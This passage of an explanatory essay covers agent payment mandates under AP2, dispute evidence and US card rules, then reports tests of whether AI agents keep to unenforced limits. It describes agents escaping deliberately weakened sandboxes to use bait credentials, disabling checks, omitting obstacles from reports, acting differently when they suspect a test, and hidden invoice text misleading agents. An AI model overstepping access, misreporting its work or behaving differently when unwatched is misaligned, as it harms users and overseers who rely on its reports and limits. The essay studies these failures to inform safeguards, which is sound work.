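AP2 is in use, at least in the United States. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, published on 17 November 2026, announced that Gemini now makes purchases through the protocol. Customers can pay with supported Visa and Mastercard cards, with American Express to follow, and can set a spending cap in advance.

TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini* reports that Google Wallet now has a page showing each task's budget, expiry date and permitted shops. These are much like the terms of an open mandate. To change a task, the customer has to cancel it and create a new one. PYMNTS's *Google Brings Its Wallet to the iPhone* (2026) reports that customers can also confirm a purchase before Gemini makes it. It is unclear how often Gemini buys without this confirmation, so the launch is weak evidence about how well open mandates work in practice.

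Many customers may prefer to confirm payments themselves. A survey in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

### What the signatures prove in a dispute

If the customer tells her bank that she never approved the $138 payment, the bank can check her claim against the signed records. The shop's signature fixes the basket and the price. The open mandates contain the conditions, and the closed ones prove that a particular agent key accepted this basket. The bank recomputes the hash of the shop's record, compares it with the hash in both closed mandates, and confirms that the receipts refer to those mandates.

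Before deciding a dispute, the bank has to obtain the records. The wallet, the card network and the processor may have the payment mandate, but only the shop and the agent are expected to have the checkout mandate, which lists what the customer bought. Both mandates contain the same hash, so the bank can identify which checkout mandate to ask for. The specification doesn't define how the bank requests it, how long anyone must keep it or how the bank should decide the dispute.

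If the agent's provider signed the open mandates on the customer's behalf, the mandates prove only that the provider vouched for her consent. This is reasonable evidence against a complaint about the shop, but much weaker evidence against a claim that the provider's screen misled her or never appeared.

The records would help with some complaints more than others:

| Complaint | What the records show | What they leave open |
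|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this" | Whose key signed the conditions | Whether the screen worked and she understood it |
| "It spent more than my limit" | The limit and the amount | Who pays for the failed check |
| "It bought the wrong shoes" | Whether the basket met her conditions | What she told the agent |
| "The shoes never came" | What the shop agreed to sell | Whether it delivered them |

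Other rules determine who bears the loss. Card networks set rules for reversing a payment and dividing the cost between the customer's bank and the shop's side. In the US, federal Regulation Z protects customers who use credit cards, and Regulation E protects those who use debit cards or make other electronic transfers from a consumer's account.

Under Regulation Z, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. Use is unauthorized if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, generally within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

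Regulation E offers less protection to someone who has let another person use her account. If she gave that person her card or other means of access, the person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorized, even if they exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The regulation also gives her no equivalent right to dispute a payment for goods that never arrived, although the card network's rules may provide one.

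Suppose a faulty check lets the agent pay $240 despite the $150 limit. With a credit card, the open payment mandate is good evidence that the agent had no actual authority for the payment. The shop might argue that the agent had apparent authority, since the shop saw only the checkout mandate, which doesn't contain the limit. With a debit card, the bank could argue that the cardholder gave the agent access to her account and is therefore liable for what it overspent. She could reply that she gave it access only up to $150.

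Both regulations are about a person who uses someone else's card or account. It isn't settled whether an agent's provider counts as that person or whether the agent is just the customer's tool. If it is a tool, a bank might say that the customer made the payment herself.

A mandate can hurt the customer as well as help her. If the agent meets her conditions but buys from the more expensive of two shops, her signature on those conditions makes it harder for her to argue that the purchase was unauthorized. She would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or on any claim she has against the agent's provider.

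The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation. Luitel points out in Fortune that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the customer's instruction to the records held by the shop and the payment service.

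### Visa, Mastercard and the card networks' shared framework

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly addresses how a shop recognises an agent. The agent signs its requests, and any shop can check the signature against a published key, according to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*. AP2 leaves this kind of identification to other protocols, so a shop could use both. From the signature alone, the shop can learn which agent is asking, but not what the customer allowed it to buy. Visa is also piloting its protocol for invoice payments with Bill.com and Billtrust.

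Mastercard's approach is closer to AP2. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has also contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, the framework links the customer's identity, her instructions and the agent's action in one tamper-resistant record. Each party sees only the parts it needs. Mastercard plans to build the framework into Agent Pay, its service for agent purchases.

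Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how a customer's consent is defined and communicated, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence. In practice the two overlap a good deal, since AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. Verifiable Intent can work without AP2, which would help a bank that receives payments from agents using several protocols.

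EMVCo, the body that manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS reports that the framework's proposed Intent Services would let companies involved in a payment register and retrieve what the customer authorized, before, during and after the transaction. A bank handling a dispute could then look up the customer's conditions itself instead of asking the shop or the agent's provider.

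## How well AI models keep to limits that no software enforces

A wallet can refuse a $240 payment under a $150 mandate, but nothing in AP2 makes the agent ask the customer when it isn't sure which shoes she meant. The accounting service can enforce the invoice mandate's period and $500 maximum, but the model largely determines whether the agent keeps to the mandate's purpose, asks, reports and stops when required, and follows whatever the manager thought too obvious to write down.

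The agent receives these terms as text, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company's software gives a model before it starts. The model chooses its next action based on these terms, the manager's request, the invoices and the results of its own tool calls. No separate component enforces the rule "leave large discrepancies unadjusted". The agent follows the rule only if the model interprets it as the manager meant it and training has taught the model to give the rule more weight than finishing the job.

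### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026, is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking consequential actions need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

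Several of the document's examples are close to the invoice task. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one where a user wants a business trip to London. The model should first propose precise limits, with a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the bookings. It must then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. This amounts to a small mandate that only the model itself enforces.

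In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. A third user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring bills below $5,000 without asking, but the model should still stop if there is a problem with the bank details.

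In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version of the spec with the previous one. Under a new note, the model shouldn't use delegation or indirect action to get around a prohibition. For example, an invoice agent that may not email suppliers shouldn't have a helper do it. The model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

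However, OpenAI has lowered the rank of the general principle of controlling and communicating side effects. It used to be a root-level rule, which only OpenAI can change, but users can now explicitly override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the principle now comes with clearer guidance on authorization. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference, since users could already authorize most side effects.

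Mowshowitz also objects to the rule for limits that users set for themselves. Under this rule, if a user asks the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with her and order the cake if she confirms the exception. He thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. The rule would have suited the code freeze at Replit reasonably well, because the agent would have had to ask before changing anything. Someone who wants a firmer limit needs to put it where a later chat message can't remove it, such as in an approved mandate that a server enforces.

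Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave and wants all other training and instructions to be consistent with its letter and spirit.

Both documents set out aims for how models should behave. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those models are now old, and the score also covers areas like honesty and prohibited content, so it is weak evidence about whether a current agent would stay within a task.

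### Anthropic's sandbox tests

Researchers can test whether a model keeps to a limit only if the model is able to break it. Anthropic runs such tests in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

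A second test, Siren, separates different kinds of overstepping. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks with something useful just outside the sandbox. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) sets out the design:

1. The researchers built 26 sandboxes, from light separations to complete virtual machines. Each has a configuration error or a publicly known vulnerability that is easy to find.
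2. The agent gets an ordinary system administration job. Some of the jobs are impossible to finish from inside.
3. Outside is a bait, such as a credential, an important file or a service that imitates the internet.
4. Added text tempts the agent without permitting it to leave, for example by telling it to search thoroughly or by stressing the urgency.
5. AI judges removed scenarios that were unrealistic or that did in fact authorize leaving.

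This produced more than 1,700 scenarios. The researchers recorded whether the agent looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which they call misaligned use.

| Model | First test: used files or credentials from outside | Siren: misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
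| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The columns measure different things, so the gap between 3.1% and 1.6% doesn't mean Mythos 5.2 behaved better in Siren. Both columns show a large fall from the older models to the newer ones. Anthropic attributes part of this fall to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this isn't enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2.

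The newer models still looked or reached outside their limits in 21–32% of Siren's scenarios. Some of this is probably innocent, since an agent investigating a failing job may inspect whatever it can see. But looking can itself breach a mandate, for example if the invoice agent opens the payroll folder, even if it changes nothing there.

### What happens when the limit is written down

In Siren's basic scenarios, the agent isn't told to stay inside its sandbox. The researchers also ran a version with a system prompt that describes the sandbox and adds six rules, including bans on reading the host computer's files and using credentials that don't belong to the task, and an instruction to stop and report if the agent lacks something it needs. Although the access stayed open, the models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often. For the recent models, the rate was about 2% or less, according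 to Anthropic's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

This is the best evidence here for writing limits into a mandate even when no service can enforce them. It also suggests that much of the earlier overstepping happened because agents had to guess where the boundary was and guessed in favour of finishing the job.

In *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, Faisal (2026) reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure from the prompt changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. The rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models when the researchers removed wording that put the model in charge of its machine or asked for a thorough search and a list of what it had checked. So a manager who mentions that the books close on Friday probably does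 little harm, but a template that begins "you have full control of this system" may do a lot, even if its writer only meant that the agent needn't ask before restarting a program. In October 2026, OpenAI likewise reported cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as permission they didn't have.

Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, which reduced how often they reached outside it by 7 to 33 points. Without the tool, a stuck agent can either use the weakness or give up on the task, and the tool gives it a useful alternative. The duty to ask in the invoice mandate may work for the same reason, provided the agent can reach the manager and she answers.

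The researchers then combined the rules and the reporting tool with a filter that checks each command before it runs. With all three in place, no model reached outside in more than 3.7% of scenarios, and only Mythos 5 still misused anything it found there, in 0.1% of scenarios. Because the filter enforces limits, this result no longer measures the models alone. Anthropic also tuned the filter on the same scenarios and warns that it may miss more in new ones.

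### Workplace tests and unreported obstacles

OpenAI has tested its models on simulated office work, where overstepping is less dramatic than a sandbox escape and closer to the finance manager's concerns. OpenAI includes unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access in this category. In one evaluation, which covered failures such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Asking for confirmation and adding an automated review reduced these outcomes further.

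A company can't work out how many failures to expect from a relative figure alone. An 89% reduction could lower a model's failure rate from 10% to 1.1% or from 1% to 0.11%, and the difference is large for someone running thousands of tasks.

The next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

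For a mandate with a duty to report, this is a serious weakness. Suppose the file with August's orders is missing, so the invoice agent can't check 90 of the 300 invoices. It reconciles the other 210 and reports that the work is done. It has made no improper request that an enforcement point could refuse, and the accounting service's log contains only correct adjustments. The manager could easily find the gap by requiring a result for every invoice number and counting them, but she has to think of it beforehand. She also can't assume that a model which oversteps less will report better, since here overstepping decreased while reporting got worse.

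### Rates depend on the scenario

Anthropic says Siren's rates don't estimate how often models overstep in real use. The researchers chose scenarios that tempt models and ran them without the safeguards in released products. Most invoices contain no exposed credential, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower. It could be higher in other settings, especially when someone is trying to misdirect the agent. The UK institute's hacking test, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines, also doesn't show how often models would overstep in bookkeeping.

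A figure from monitored use is closer to what a company wants. In a report that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found overstepping, such as disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). The overstepping served to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own. Monitoring can miss cases, so the true rate may be higher. A job also takes many completions. If the invoice agent needed 200, and each had an independent 0.01% chance of overstepping, the chance of overstepping at least once during the job would be almost 2%.

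Another difficulty is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. In Siren, Anthropic detected this suspicion in 67% of scenarios with Sonnet 5.5. In Anthropic's other tests, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model may keep to its limits because it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic can't tell whether the models reach outside their limits less often because they suspect a test, or whether training produced both the suspicion and the restraint.

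Suspecting a test may also have the opposite effect. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports O'Rahilly as saying that other Anthropic experiments suggest Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. That fits an incident in which Mythos 5 noticed signs that its targets were real, persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and carried on. If this is the usual pattern, the tests overstate the danger in ordinary work, but a model could still mistake an unusual real task for an exercise. OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real is meant for this case. It seems unwise to assume either pattern until someone has compared the same model on the same task with and without the suspicion that it is being tested.

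### A small chance repeated a thousand times

Suppose an accounting firm runs the reconciliation for 1,000 clients, and the agent has a 0.1% chance of breaching its mandate on each job. If the jobs are independent, the chance of no breach at all is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

*1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

or 63%. The same formula gives the other combinations:

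| Chance of a breach per task | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To have a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 jobs without a breach, the firm would need an agent that fails about once in 20,000 jobs.

Breaches may not be independent, because the firm's agents all use the same model and probably the same prompt, so a sentence that misleads one agent may mislead many. For example, a supplier that puts the same hidden text in its invoices to 40 clients could cause 40 breaches in a morning. If the average stays at one breach per 1,000 jobs, this clustering lowers the chance of having any breach but raises the number that occur together.

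Tests of the usual size can't establish rates this low. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For roughly 1,700 scenarios, that is 0.18%. So a result of zero failures in Siren is compatible with a higher failure rate than the one in the accounting firm's example, even if the firm's work resembled the scenarios. The scenarios also come from only 26 sandboxes, so they aren't 1,700 independent trials.

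Searching old records gives a larger sample but not necessarily better evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems. That is a rate of less than one in 100 million. But the first scan found no sign of internet access in most of the transcripts, so the rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it can reach outside systems.

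### Judgment or outside enforcement

One response is to improve the model's judgment and rely on it for whatever the mandate leaves out. OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, which are often the ones where people most need help. In Mowshowitz's account of the new Spec, a user asks for chicken pad thai for under $20, and the model has access to an old order that mentions her severe peanut allergy. Before ordering, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, which no spending limit or list of restaurants would have prompted it to do.

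The invoice task has many similar cases, including the changed bank details and the credit note the agent should look for, and nobody will write a constraint for each one. Recent improvements in the models also support this position, because Mythos 5.2 is a much better choice for unsupervised judgment than Mythos 5, which would have been a poor one.

OpenAI accepts a limit on this position, because a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model may raise a consideration, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision. This is close to the German rule that a representative must normally ask before departing from instructions. OpenAI's approach works only if the model detects that it is departing from its instructions, which an agent fails to do when it treats "search thoroughly"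 as permission to leave its sandbox.

The opposing position is that anything important has to be enforced outside the model. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* argues that the risk lies in the environment, not the model, and that isolation is now a primary safeguard. It cites incidents in which faulty isolation let models reach real systems. In one, however, an unnamed research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which the article takes as a sign that restraint can be trained. Other models continued in an equally faulty environment, so the model evidently mattered too.

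The Siren test shows that clear rules help a lot when a technical barrier is flawed. It can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any technical barrier, because Anthropic had deliberately broken every barrier in the test. Anthropic says that its measures don't replace fixing the sandbox.

The case for enforcement seems much stronger for limits that software can test, mainly because of the arithmetic above. Enforcement limits how much damage a breach can do, however often the model commits one. If the accounting service caps each job at $5,000 in adjustments and one breach is expected in 1,000 jobs, the firm risks at most about $5,000 on average over those jobs, which it can absorb. If the agent can also delete a client's ledger, the same breach rate is unacceptable, and no test of practical size would show that a new model's rate was low enough.

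Software can't enforce the remaining terms so easily. It can check that a report arrived by Friday and lists every invoice, but not whether the agent looked hard enough for a credit note or should have been less sure of itself. For these terms the company has to rely on the agent's judgment, but it can at least test that judgment on the company's own work. If a bookkeeper rechecks 30 of the 300 invoices each quarter, chosen at random after the agent has finished, she has a 10% chance of catching a particular bad entry and about a 65% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. This check is far too weak to protect against a rare disaster, but good enough to detect an agent that habitually adjusts differences away.
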